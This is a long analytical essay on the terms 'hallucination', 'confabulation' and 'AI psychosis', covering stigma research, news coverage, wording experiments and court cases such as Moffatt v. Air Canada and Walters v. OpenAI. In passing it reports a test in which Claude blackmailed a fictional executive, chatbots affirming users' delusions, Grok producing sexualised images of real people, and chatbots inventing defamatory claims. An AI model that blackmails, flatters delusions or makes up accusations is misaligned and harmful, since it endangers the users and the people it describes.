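The nearest well-studied case is "schizophrenic", which journalists often use to describe anything inconsistent or undecided. Duckworth and colleagues (2003) found that about 28% of mentions of schizophrenia in a sample of American newspapers were metaphorical, against about 1% of mentions of cancer. Chopra and Doody (2007) put the figure at about 11% in British national newspapers, and also found almost no metaphorical use of cancer. Joseph and colleagues (2015) found that Twitter posts about schizophrenia were more often negative, sarcastic and medically inappropriate than posts about diabetes.

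The comparison with cancer makes journalists' treatment of cancer look slightly better than it is, because newspapers report on the disease so often that even a large number of metaphors would make up a small share of the mentions. Still, more than a quarter of the mentions of schizophrenia in those American papers were metaphors, and the metaphor relies on the common but mistaken belief that schizophrenia means a split personality.

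Such counts measure what people write, not whether reading "schizophrenic weather" makes someone less willing to rent a flat to a person with schizophrenia. Research on person-first language comes closer to testing this. Some studies find that people who say "person with schizophrenia" hold less stigmatising attitudes than people who say "schizophrenic", but others find no link. Even where there is a link, the reason may be that people who already think well of patients choose the kinder phrase. One suggestion is that people's past experiences sustain stigma more than language does.

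No study seems to have measured whether the terms "AI hallucination" or "AI psychosis" change attitudes to people with mental illness. None of the five references in the editorial by Hatem and colleagues is a study of stigma. The University of Potsdam's *Towards a critical examination of the term hallucination* (2025), which announces Annette Gerstenberg's paper on the word's history, calls the AI sense "potentially stigmatizing", and current evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

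Researchers could easily test whether the word "hallucination" increases stigma. They could give half of a large group several articles about chatbot "hallucinations" and the other half the same articles with "false statements" instead. A week later, in what looked like a separate survey, they could ask everyone how far they would trust a witness who sometimes hears voices. Clearly lower trust in the first group would be the first direct evidence for this effect. A null result would not settle the question, because a few articles are little exposure compared with years of headlines.

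### Who bears the burden of the next word

Several critics of "hallucination" would replace it with "confabulation", which also names a symptom. *"Confabulating" instead of "hallucinating" in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?* recommends the change partly to avoid stigmatising people who hallucinate. It also says that confabulation occurs in conditions "ranging from harmful alcohol use to neurocognitive disorders", a group that includes dementia. If calling a chatbot's errors hallucinations harms people with schizophrenia, calling them confabulations should also harm people with dementia or alcohol-related memory loss, who face stigma too and many of whom would find it hard to object in a medical journal. Maleki and colleagues observed that "confabulation" and "delusion" both bring back the link with mental illness.

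Sui and colleagues defend "confabulation" as more neutral because healthy people confabulate too, but healthy people also hallucinate, so the same defence applies to "hallucination". A more relevant difference is that few people outside medicine know the word "confabulation", so there is less prejudice for it to evoke. That advantage would shrink if every newspaper adopted the word.

Østergaard and Nielbo, who asked GPT-3.5 what to call its mistakes, suggest alternatives from logic that don't stigmatise patients. The Center for Humanities Computing gives "non sequitur" and "hasty generalization" as examples. These terms suit an answer that doesn't follow from the evidence, but they poorly describe an invented court case, which isn't based on any evidence. "False statement" and "nonexistent case" are more accurate and don't stigmatise patients either.

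The objection therefore lacks evidence that the phrase affects people's attitudes towards mental illness. It doesn't justify telling computer scientists that they are harming patients, but it better supports taking care where readers are likely to encounter both the clinical and the technical meaning. A leaflet about chatbots for people recovering from psychosis should say that the program can give false answers, because "the program can hallucinate" might confuse its readers as well as hurt them, and the plain wording has no drawback.

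### Whether "AI psychosis" shames the people it describes

"AI psychosis" can stigmatise people more directly, because the word applies to a person and newspapers often use it in stories about violence. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* lists four of the best-known cases: Chail's plan to kill the Queen, the suicides of two teenagers, and Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother and himself after ChatGPT had repeatedly affirmed his belief that she was poisoning him. An essay in The Mighty (2020), on how the misuse of "psychotic" sounds to someone who has psychosis, points out that most people with psychosis are no threat to others, which will be hard to believe for anyone who learns about psychosis mainly from these four cases.

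The label could also keep people from getting help. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* argues that users with strong attachments to chatbots may fear being called psychotic and hide their feelings from the people best placed to notice trouble, such as relatives and doctors. Many of these users are not ill. The paper compares falling in love with a chatbot to mourning a film character, which nobody treats as a symptom because the film-makers intended viewers to feel that way. Likewise, a company that designs a chatbot to seem affectionate should expect some customers to grow fond of it.

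Michigan Medicine reports that the sooner people get specialised care after their symptoms begin, the better they respond to treatment and the better they do in the long run. DuBrul describes a woman with schizophrenia whose speech most people cannot follow, and who uses ChatGPT constantly because it makes her feel heard for the first time in her life. He doesn't know how to dismiss that, though he thinks ChatGPT's endless patience is also dangerous for her. She is unlikely to tell a doctor about the conversations if she expects the doctor to label them an illness.

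Nobody has shown that the label "AI psychosis" frightens people away from care. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, told the Harvard Gazette that after reading about AI psychosis he expected a wave of patients at his clinic, but it never came. He thinks this is because the condition is rare, though it could also be because frightened users stayed at home.

### Whether it helps families to notice

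The name may also bring people to a doctor sooner, since worried relatives can search for it. PsySSA uses the term in an article that lists warning signs such as losing sleep to continue a conversation, becoming secretive about it, and feeling that the AI understands you as nobody else does. Michigan Medicine's list includes withdrawing from other people and falling behind at school or work. Both lists would be just as useful under another heading, so the label helps by leading people to them.

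The term "AI psychosis" might also make the illness easier to admit to, because it puts part of the blame on a product. Some families will accept it more readily than "schizophrenia". The risk is that they take away the phone and assume nothing more needs to be done. The term could also lead people to see those whose psychosis came from a chatbot as victims while dismissing everyone else with psychosis as mad.

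Clinical labels sometimes bring practical benefits. In their guide, Petrussa and colleagues quote a parent whose family needed the psychosis label to qualify for a payment from the local council, and for whom the money "made a crucial difference". Young contributors called the word "psychosis" affirming but also scary. "AI psychosis" can offer little of this help, because it is not a diagnosis and is unlikely to qualify anyone for such a payment.

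*Rethinking AI Psychosis* gives a political reason to keep the term. A provocative name draws attention to companies' responsibility for what they release, and where regulation is weak it may be one of the few ways to put pressure on them. This is a fair point, but any shame would fall on the users, while the public would get most of the benefit. Campaigners could achieve much the same effect with "chatbot harms", which names the product without calling the user's sanity into question.

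Katie Parrott, who has a psychiatric diagnosis and "a habit of throwing stray thoughts into ChatGPT", began writing *Is This Mania, What I Have, Or Is This Superintelligence?* on a morning when she noticed warning signs in herself during a brainstorm. She knew which signs to watch for because she had already been diagnosed. People in their first episode, who made up most of the AI psychosis cases in the Vanderbilt records, usually don't have that advantage, so they depend more on someone else asking about them.

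Spencer Roux, the patient adviser who worked with Torous, stresses that psychosis is treatable. "You have to have hope that people in treatment can get better," he told the Harvard Gazette. A frightened user is more likely to take that in if the doctor hasn't started with a label. The young people who advised Petrussa and colleagues wanted staff to build trust before asking difficult questions, and then use the patient's own words. A doctor could start by asking what the chatbot is like to talk to and how late the conversations run, and bring up psychosis once she has reason to think the patient has it.

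## What the news says, and whether wording changes what readers think

Critics of "hallucination" and "AI psychosis" usually assume that such words shape public opinion. Whether they do depends on how often journalists describe AI in human terms, and on whether those descriptions change what readers think of AI.

### How often journalists give AI a mind

News writers seldom say outright that AI thinks or knows something. Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues searched a corpus of more than 20 billion words of news for mental verbs with "AI" or "ChatGPT" as their subject, and found few examples. The most common mental verb was "needs" for "AI" (661 times) and "knows" for "ChatGPT" (32 times). Iowa State University's *Are we giving AI a pulse through language?* presents the research as a way for professional writers to reflect on how they describe AI.

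Even 661 may overstate the problem, because a sentence saying that AI needs electricity doesn't imply that AI has a mind. In other ways the counts are too low, because a search for two subjects misses "the chatbot lied" and "the model believed", and a search for verbs misses the noun in "AI hallucinations". The total is also hard to judge without knowing how often the corpus mentions AI.

Human-like wording looks much more common when researchers read whole articles. In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined 49 articles about AI that BBC News, the *New York Times* and *The Register* published in May and June 2023. Annotators labelled every sentence that made a claim. They counted "the model learnt" as ambiguous, because an expert would read it as a technical term, and "the model understands" as explicitly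 human-like. Of the 49 articles, 43 (88%) contained at least one phrase of either kind, and 23 contained an explicitly human-like one.

Yet 75.5% of the claims in those articles had no human-like wording, and only 7.3% used it explicitly. The two results are compatible because an average article made about 15 claims. If a quarter of claims use human-like wording, almost any article of that length will include some. Regular readers of AI news will therefore often see a program described as something that "understands" or "says" things, but usually among plainer sentences.

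The subject matter of the news changed too. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, analysed 5,846 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, coverage of AI rose tenfold, focused more on experts and political leaders, and associated AI more closely with danger. The human qualities that journalists ascribed to AI also changed. People who grew more worried about AI in 2023 might therefore have been responding to warnings in the news rather than to its wording, and only an experiment can separate the two effects.

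### Which cases reach the news

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* attributes public concern about AI psychosis largely to a few well-known cases, such as Chail's plan to kill the Queen, and to lawsuits filed in 2024 and 2025 against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Both sources favour extreme cases. A lawsuit requires a serious injury and a family willing to sue, and it gives reporters a detailed account written by one side. If a man believes for a month that his chatbot is conscious and then loses interest, there is no lawsuit or news story.

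*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) provides a comparison with the cases that editors choose to cover. It collected 185 reports of harm through a survey of users and people who knew them. The researchers judged that delusions were present in 102 of the reports (55.1%). Among these, grandiose beliefs (56.9%) were more common than persecutory ones (34.3%), and the most frequent theme was that the AI was conscious. The beliefs of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother thinking that she was poisoning him, are therefore not typical of these delusions.

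Respondents mentioned earlier mental illness in 32.4% of cases and earlier psychosis in 5.9%. Other cases may have involved earlier illness that respondents did not know about or preferred not to mention. The survey also has a selection problem, because people who noticed no harm had no reason to answer it.

Most respondents who said when the harm began put it between April and September 2025, the same months in which the press was reporting its first wave of cases. More people may have been harmed then, perhaps because more were using chatbots, but the coverage may also have led people to recognise a problem and report it.

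Editors' choices also affected early research, because Hamilton Morrin and colleagues took the cases for their review from the news and could describe only people whom reporters had found. This was a reasonable way to begin when hospitals had few records, but news cases cannot show what is typical. The Vanderbilt study avoided this problem by starting from medical notes.

Headlines also differ in how firmly they attribute a death to a chatbot. Bloomberg Government's headline on the death of Jonathan Gavalas said Gemini was "Accused of Coaching" him to suicide, which makes clear that this is an allegation. O'Brien's headline began by saying Gemini "was a deadly 'AI wife'", which presents the chatbot's part in his death as fact. Neither headline used a clinical term, so an editor could avoid "AI psychosis" and still tell readers that a chatbot had caused a death before any court had ruled.

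### An apology written to order

In late December 2025, people on the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. One user then told Grok to write a heartfelt apology for an image of two young girls. It produced a message of deep regret, and news outlets reported in headlines that Grok had apologised. Another user asked for a defiant non-apology, and Grok produced that too.

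Reuters attributed to Grok the explanation that lapses in safeguards had led to such images. That explanation did not come from xAI, the company that makes Grok, which replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Reuters asked for comment.

"Grok apologises" suggests that somebody has accepted responsibility. When a company's chief executive apologises, reporters can ask what she knew and hold her to any promise she makes. Grok's message showed only what the program would write when a user asked for remorse, not that anyone at xAI was sorry or that an engineer had changed anything. The explanation about safeguards had the same weakness, since a chatbot can generate a plausible account of its maker's actions without any information about them.

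A more accurate headline would have been "Grok generates apology at user's request", followed in the story by whatever xAI had said. It is duller, but readers could see from it that the company had yet to answer. The verb in the original headline was misleading because it presented the program as the speaker and left out the user who requested the text and the company that built the product. The headline didn't use a clinical word either.

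Critics say such wording shields companies from blame. If so, changing the wording of a text should change how readers assign responsibility.

### The same articles in two wordings

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They analysed answers from 815 Americans who had no background in computer science and had passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, then answered more questions.

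Two sets of articles dealt with large language models, and two with recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films on Netflix. For each subject, the researchers edited the same published articles into a human-like version and a plain one. In the plain version, they replaced verbs strongly associated with people and described the program as a tool people use rather than as an actor. In the human-like version of one article, language models struggled with arithmetic and then suddenly had "an epiphany". In the plain version, their accuracy stayed low and then suddenly improved.

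A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, including an interview with Geoffrey Hinton about his fears and an account of an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed a fictional executive. The researchers used this group to check whether one reading session could change opinions at all. If it could not, finding no effect of wording would be weak evidence that wording doesn't matter.

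The table shows the average change in some of the answers for language models, alongside the changes among people who read about the dangers. The first two rows use five-point scales. In the last two, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system from 1 (most responsible) to 3 (least responsible) for various harms, so a positive change means they assigned less responsibility.

| Outcome | Human-like wording | Plain wording | Danger articles | Evidence that wording had no effect |
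|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (higher is better) | +0.13 | +0.13 | −0.40 | 6.6 |
| Confidence in safety testing | +0.18 | +0.27 | −0.32 | 3.1 |
| Developer's rank for responsibility | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.05 | 4.9 |
| AI system's rank for responsibility | +0.01 | +0.07 | −0.07 | 2.8 |

The last column gives a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results:

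Bayes factor = probability of the data if wording has no effect ÷ probability of the data if it has one

A factor of 6.6 means that the data are 6.6 times as likely if wording makes no difference as they are if it does. Hou and colleagues treat factors between one third and 3 as inconclusive. When they combined the results for language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, which was whether AI will equal human teachers within 10 to 20 years.

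Reading about danger had a clear effect. The Bayes factor in favour of a change was about 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society and 37 for confidence in safety testing. The questions on safety testing differed before and after the reading, which could have produced a change by itself, but confidence fell only in the group that read about danger and rose in the other four. The danger articles also described AI in very human terms, as the blackmail story shows, so the result shows that the survey could detect a change of opinion, but not that the facts alone caused it.

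The evidence against a wording effect is weaker for small effects than for moderate ones. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect researchers would expect if there were one. Hou and colleagues first assumed a typical effect of about an eighth of each scale, and the results favoured no effect for seven of the 13 language-model outcomes. When they halved the expected effect, only two of those seven still met their own threshold for favouring no effect. On this evidence, a single reading of human-like prose is unlikely to change opinions much, but a slight shift remains possible.

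The word "hallucination" did not appear in any of the five sets of articles. Hou and colleagues mention it only in their introduction, as an example of a term that critics consider misleading. The articles about language models were explainers and a product announcement with little about invented facts. The experiment therefore tested verbs such as "think" and "understand" in fairly neutral texts, and its result may not apply to a clinical word in a story about a chatbot's false answer.

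Participants also wrote a short description of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. Among those who read about language models, people given the human-like version did not use more human-like language in their descriptions than people given the plain version. This counts against the idea that readers pick up such language from articles, at least within a single session.

### Whether human-like descriptions win trust

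Wording might affect trust even if it doesn't change opinions about society. Inie and colleagues tested this with 954 people. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advisers and two personal assistants, and wrote two descriptions of each product, one in human-like terms and one in plain terms. Participants saw the human-like description of one product in each pair and the plain description of the other. They then chose which product they would trust more for their own use or which would give most users better results.

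When people chose for themselves, they picked the product with the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51%. The figure was also 51% when they thought about other users. Neither result differs reliably from an even split.

People did show a preference for some products. For personal assistants, they chose the human-like description about 56% of the time in each of two rounds of the experiment, although the second round used a different class of humanising language. For drones, people favoured the plain descriptions in the first round but not in the second. A few differences would arise by chance among so many products and age groups, so the repeated result for the assistants is more convincing.

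Participants themselves pointed out a limit of the method. Some distrusted both products and chose what the researchers call the lesser of two evils. One was more willing to let AI transport goods than people. A forced choice shows which product people prefer, but it would not detect a phrase that made them trust both products more.

John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy (2025) instead changed a single label. They gave 478 people a text about guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them to judge scenarios involving AI in cars. The label made no significant difference to those judgments, but in their general impressions, people who had read about "trustworthy" AI rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent. Because benevolence is a human trait, the word "trustworthy" may have encouraged them to see the car as slightly more human.

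### Grammar and blame

Blame is more likely to depend on grammar, because the subject of a sentence often identifies who did something. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an earlier experiment about a restaurant accident. Some people read that Mrs Smith "toppled the candle", and others that "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin. The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay for more of the damage. A later study found the same.

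Petersen and Almor applied the idea to AI by asking 122 students at the University of South Carolina to read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose advice on treating a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. One version said Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". The other said, in the passive voice, that the recommendation was generated by the program, and did not mention an error. The students rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were on a scale from 1 to 100.

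The AI's average responsibility rating was almost the same whether the text presented it as an actor (49.9) or as a tool (49.1). Averages describe these ratings poorly because many clustered at 0, 50 and 100, so the researchers relied on a statistical model that also included the students' experience with AI. In that model, less experienced students held the AI more responsible when the text presented it as an actor (p = 0.032), but more experienced students did not.

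The paper also concludes that this wording made students hold the company less responsible. This is harder to accept, partly because the company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher with the actor wording (72.1 against 69.3). The paper reports a stronger reduction among experienced students, but the two relevant terms in its model have opposite signs, which normally means an effect shrinks or reverses as experience grows. The finding about the AI's own responsibility is more consistent with the rest of the paper, though it comes from one story and one fairly small group of students.

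Responsibility ratings varied much more with students' experience of AI than with the story's wording. The quarter with the least experience gave AI an average rating of 59.6, and the quarter with the most gave it 33.8, a gap of almost 26 points. The average ratings for the two versions of the story differed by less than one point.

The two versions differed in word choice as well as grammar. The actor version contained the word "error" and a statement that the program "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew". A student who held the AI more responsible might have been reacting to any of these words, so the experiment cannot show whether "error" is a safer word than "hallucination".

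### Companions, machines and tools

Messages that openly present a chatbot as a companion have a clearer effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025), 470 Americans watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The videos explained how a language model predicts the next word, suggested everyday tasks for it, or presented it as a social partner that could connect with people. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions.

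People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The gap was about half a point each for emotional and cognitive capacities, but almost zero for physiological ones, such as feeling tired. The gap remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard.

Believing that a model has more of a mind did not make people trust it more. On another seven-point scale, those who watched the companion video rated their trust in the model's output at 4.31, compared with 4.77 for those who watched the video about tasks. People may well think that a companion is pleasant to talk to but unreliable as a source of facts.

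In a second experiment, 604 people watched the same videos or none, then answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen (the range was 74% to 77%). The video about predicting words did make viewers less likely to agree with self-contradictory answers. They agreed with 57% of them, compared with 62% for participants as a whole.

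Explaining how the program works made people somewhat more careful when an answer gave them a reason to doubt it, but it could not help them with a false answer that was consistent and fluent, as an invented court case often is.

Using a chatbot also weakened the effect of the companion message. In the second experiment, people who had seen that video rated the model's cognitive capacities at 5.83 if they had not yet worked with Theta, and at 5.41 if they had. Using a program that contradicts itself may correct some of the impressions people get from an advertisement.

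### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to conflict partly because they changed different things. Chen and colleagues changed the message itself, since a viewer who hears that a chatbot can connect with people has heard a new claim, true or false. Hou and colleagues tried to keep the articles' claims the same and change only the wording. If changing the claims affects what people think, that isn't evidence that changing the wording alone would too.

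The studies also asked people to judge different things. Petersen and Almor described an event in one of two ways and asked who was responsible for it. Hou and colleagues had people read general articles and then judge unrelated scenarios, which were worded the same for everyone. One scenario said that a restaurant's chatbot "gives incorrect information" about opening hours, so even readers of the plain articles saw a chatbot described as an actor just before they assigned blame. If grammar affects blame mainly through the sentence that describes the harm, Petersen and Almor were more likely to find an effect.

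Wording also seems to affect some readers more than others. Petersen and Almor recount that factory workers found a robot more human-like when a text said that "Paul" was waiting patiently through their lunch break than when it said that the UR-5 was in idle mode. A later study with technology students did not find this effect. The methods were not identical, but people who already have some idea of how a machine works may also rely less on how it is described.

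Studies that change how a machine looks or talks address a different question. Inie and colleagues cite an experiment in which children aged seven to nine tended to repeat wrong answers that a group of robots had unanimously given. This is worrying evidence about the influence of robots in the same room, but we can infer little from it about newspaper readers, who encounter only a journalist's description.

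### A direct test of "hallucination"

None of these experiments compared "hallucination" with "error", "fabrication" or "confabulation". Researchers could do so by writing versions of a news story about a lawyer who cites a case that a chatbot invented, changing only the word used for the false citation. Another version would use no special term and say only that the case does not exist.

The grammar should vary separately from the noun. Half the readers of each version would see the chatbot as the subject, as in "the chatbot hallucinated a case", and half would see the lawyer, as in "the lawyer filed a case that was a hallucination". Otherwise, what looks like an effect of the noun could be an effect of who appears to act, which is the problem with the word "error" in the story about Dr. A.I.

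The researchers would also have to decide how much to explain in the story. If every version says that no court decided the case, all readers get the same facts and the label may add little. In a headline, though, the label is often the only explanation. Testing the words with and without an explanation would show whether "hallucination" misleads people who know what happened, and whether people who don't know take it as a warning.

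Opinions would be a weak measure of success, because Chen and colleagues found that people's beliefs about a chatbot could change while their reliance on it stayed the same. A better test would give participants a chatbot's answer with six citations, two of them invented, and count how many citations they look up before using the answer. Participants could also divide 100 points of blame between the lawyer, the chatbot and its developer, and say whether they think the program sees things or has suffered a temporary lapse. The last two questions would directly test the main complaints about "hallucination". Participants should also explain the term in their own words, because many may not know what "confabulation" means.

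Such a study would need many more readers than the earlier ones. With about 170 people per group, roughly the number who read each text about language models in Hou and colleagues' study, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. For the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1, they would need nearly 1,600 people per group. Effects that small could still matter when millions of people read the news.

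To test repeated exposure, some participants could receive a weekly news summary that used the same term every time. After two months, they would check another set of citations. If those who read about "hallucinations" looked up more citations than those who read about "errors", the clinical word would be the better warning, even if it gave them a worse idea of how a chatbot works.

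## What the words do in law and policy

If a bank's app sends a customer's rent to a stranger, people will blame the bank for faulty software, but if its chatbot gives the customer the wrong account number, they may say that the chatbot hallucinated. Critics of the word fear that it makes the bank seem less responsible. Experiments have found that wording alone has little effect on whom ordinary readers blame, but judges and regulators also use these words, and their choice of words directly affects companies and injured people.

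### The accountability argument

The sentence "The chatbot hallucinated" makes the chatbot the subject and leaves out the company that built it. Hicks and colleagues, the philosophers who prefer "bullshit", object to "hallucination" partly for this reason. Brookings extends the complaint to laws and policies that describe AI as making decisions. Suppose a program scores applications for housing benefit, and an official rejects everyone who scores below 40. People chose the data, the purpose of the score and the cut-off. "The AI rejected her claim" leaves these people out, and the applicant needs to know who they are if she wants to appeal.

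Brookings also argues that an inspector can test a system only if the contract specifies the image conditions, the required performance and the permitted error, rather than saying that the system can "see an apple". It therefore recommends that laws use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", keep "decide" for people and institutions, and name the company responsible at each stage. By the same reasoning, a court buying a research tool should set the supplier a testable requirement, such as checking every citation against a named database and reporting how many cases it could not find, rather than asking it to "prevent hallucinations".

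Critics make the same complaint about non-psychiatric words such as "glitch." A news release from the Kansas Attorney General about a letter to AI companies includes the line "That's not a glitch in AI. It's a failure of corporate accountability."

Defenders of "hallucination" can reply that the word is useful because it is widely known. A customer who has heard that chatbots hallucinate has a reason to check the account number. The word may also make it harder for developers to plead ignorance, since a company that publishes its model's hallucination rate can hardly claim later that it did not know the model produced false statements.

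### How NIST defines "confabulation"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose a different clinical word, "confabulation". The generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists confabulation as one of twelve risks and defines it as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. It gives "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names.

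NIST reports in a footnote that "some commenters" objected that both of those names attribute human characteristics to machines. It does not say that it chose "confabulation" for that reason, or explain why the same objection would not apply to a word for patients' false memories.

A later passage widens the definition to include output that diverges from the user's input or contradicts something the program generated earlier. If a summary correctly mentions a bridge's steel arch but the article it summarizes does not, the detail is not a confabulation under the short definition but arguably is under the longer one. A hospital whose contract limited confabulations to 1% of a program's summaries of patients' records, and cited NIST, would still have to specify which definition it meant.

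NIST partly answers the complaint about accountability by calling confabulations "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". This attributes false output to people's design choices rather than to a lapse by the program. NIST could have made the same point using the word "hallucinations".

HITRUST, an organisation that certifies information security, cites NIST and also prefers "confabulation". It does so because it considers confabulation almost always undesirable, whereas it sees hallucination as often a feature of systems that involve chance. NIST uses the two words for the same thing. NIST's framework is voluntary, so neither meaning binds a company unless a law or contract adopts it.

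### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers on November 11, 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page where the airline stated that it would not consider requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week. An Air Canada employee eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the refund.

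British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

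Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it had made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance had caused a loss. None of this requires explaining how the chatbot produced the statement.

The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada does not use the word "hallucination", which might have been the wrong word for the chatbot's misleading answer. Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee could have written the answer in advance. Moffatt would have had the same claim whether an employee wrote the answer or a language model generated it.

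Air Canada's defence treated a program as the responsible party, which is the kind of argument critics fear. The airline used no clinical vocabulary, and the tribunal rejected the defence. The result modestly supports the view that a label cannot easily shift liability, though Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court.

(The decision also contains an error of its own. The two fares it lists add up to $1,640.36, but it gives the total as $1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have received $10 too little. "Error" describes that perfectly well.)

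### The radio host and the warnings

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, it produced a summary that falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. As Tedone (2026), a reputation lawyer, explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Cason gave three independent reasons: the output did not convey a defamatory meaning, OpenAI was not at fault in the way the law requires, and Walters could not show recoverable damages.

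Warnings about errors were important to the first reason. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Cason's finding that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have believed the summary without trying to verify it. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses", and he had seen repeated warnings. He also knew that the lawsuit was more recent than ChatGPT's data. Within 90 minutes he established that the accusation was false.

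Gibson Dunn, which defended OpenAI, credits the victory partly to the company's warnings about "the risks of hallucination". But MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the order as saying that ChatGPT warned Riehl it sometimes provides "factually inaccurate information". So the judge could rely on a plainly worded warning, and nothing suggests that a clinical word would have made it more effective.

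The word entered the case through OpenAI's expert witness, who testified that the company had gone to great lengths "to reduce hallucination". Walters did not rebut him, and Cason used this evidence in finding that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice. Actual malice, the standard for public figures, means publishing something while knowing it is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. The testimony would have helped OpenAI just as much if the expert had said "errors".

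Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent because it had released ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise, she reasoned, no developer, however careful, could offer a language model.

In this case, general awareness of the fault helped OpenAI more than Walters, the person it had falsely accused, because Riehl's knowledge of the fault counted against Walters and OpenAI was not penalised for its own knowledge. That weakens the reply that a well-known word puts developers on notice, at least in defamation law. People who want to sue over false statements also have reason to worry about the public's familiarity with "hallucination", apart from what the word implies about perception.

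The ruling has limited value as a precedent because Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages, so he would have lost whatever the warnings said. His best argument is still a good one. In Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compares OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says each rumour may not be true, which does not stop it from spreading. An employer who had never seen ChatGPT invent anything might read the same accusation, believe it and turn Walters down for a job.

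Tedone doubts that warnings will still matter so much when people trust AI more and rely on it at work. An American Enterprise Institute article (AEI, 2025) welcomes the ruling because it gives companies a reason to warn users and to reduce errors. The reason to warn is stronger, since a sentence at the bottom of the screen costs almost nothing. If that warning is enough to win in court, the company gains little there by making its answers more accurate, which costs more.

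Rivers and Cason reached opposite results mainly because the two readers were in different positions. Riehl was an experienced user who doubted what he read and lost nothing. Moffatt was a customer who had no reason to think one part of an airline's website was less reliable than another, and he paid for two flights because of the answer.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

A lawyer has a duty to the court to check that the cases she cites exist. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind her arguments. She violates the rule if she doesn't check, whether the case came from a chatbot or a careless assistant, or she made it up herself.

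"The chatbot hallucinated it" is therefore a poor defence, because an attorney who says it admits that nobody checked. The Ohio Supreme Court suspended the Cleveland attorney who had cited invented cases. The Florida appeals court that counted the "hallucinations" in an attorney's filings still fined the attorney and referred the matter to the state bar.

Neither outcome seems to have depended on the label, but it could make some difference to a penalty. In early 2023 a lawyer might have persuaded a judge that he didn't know a chatbot could invent a case. By 2026, judges will find that hard to believe, partly because newspapers have reported on "hallucinations" for years.

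### "Delusional outputs"

In the United States, state attorneys general enforce consumer protection law. A coalition of 42 of them (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Character.AI's developer, to demand better protection from "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (state attorneys general, 2025). A footnote to the letter defines a delusional output as one "that is either false or likely to mislead the user" and includes anthropomorphic outputs in the term.

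This definition applies a word for a person's belief to a piece of text, so an output can be delusional even if nobody is deluded. It covers an invented court case and the wrong opening year for a bridge. It also covers anthropomorphic replies, such as a chatbot saying "I'm so happy for you" to a user who mentions that she has passed an exam.

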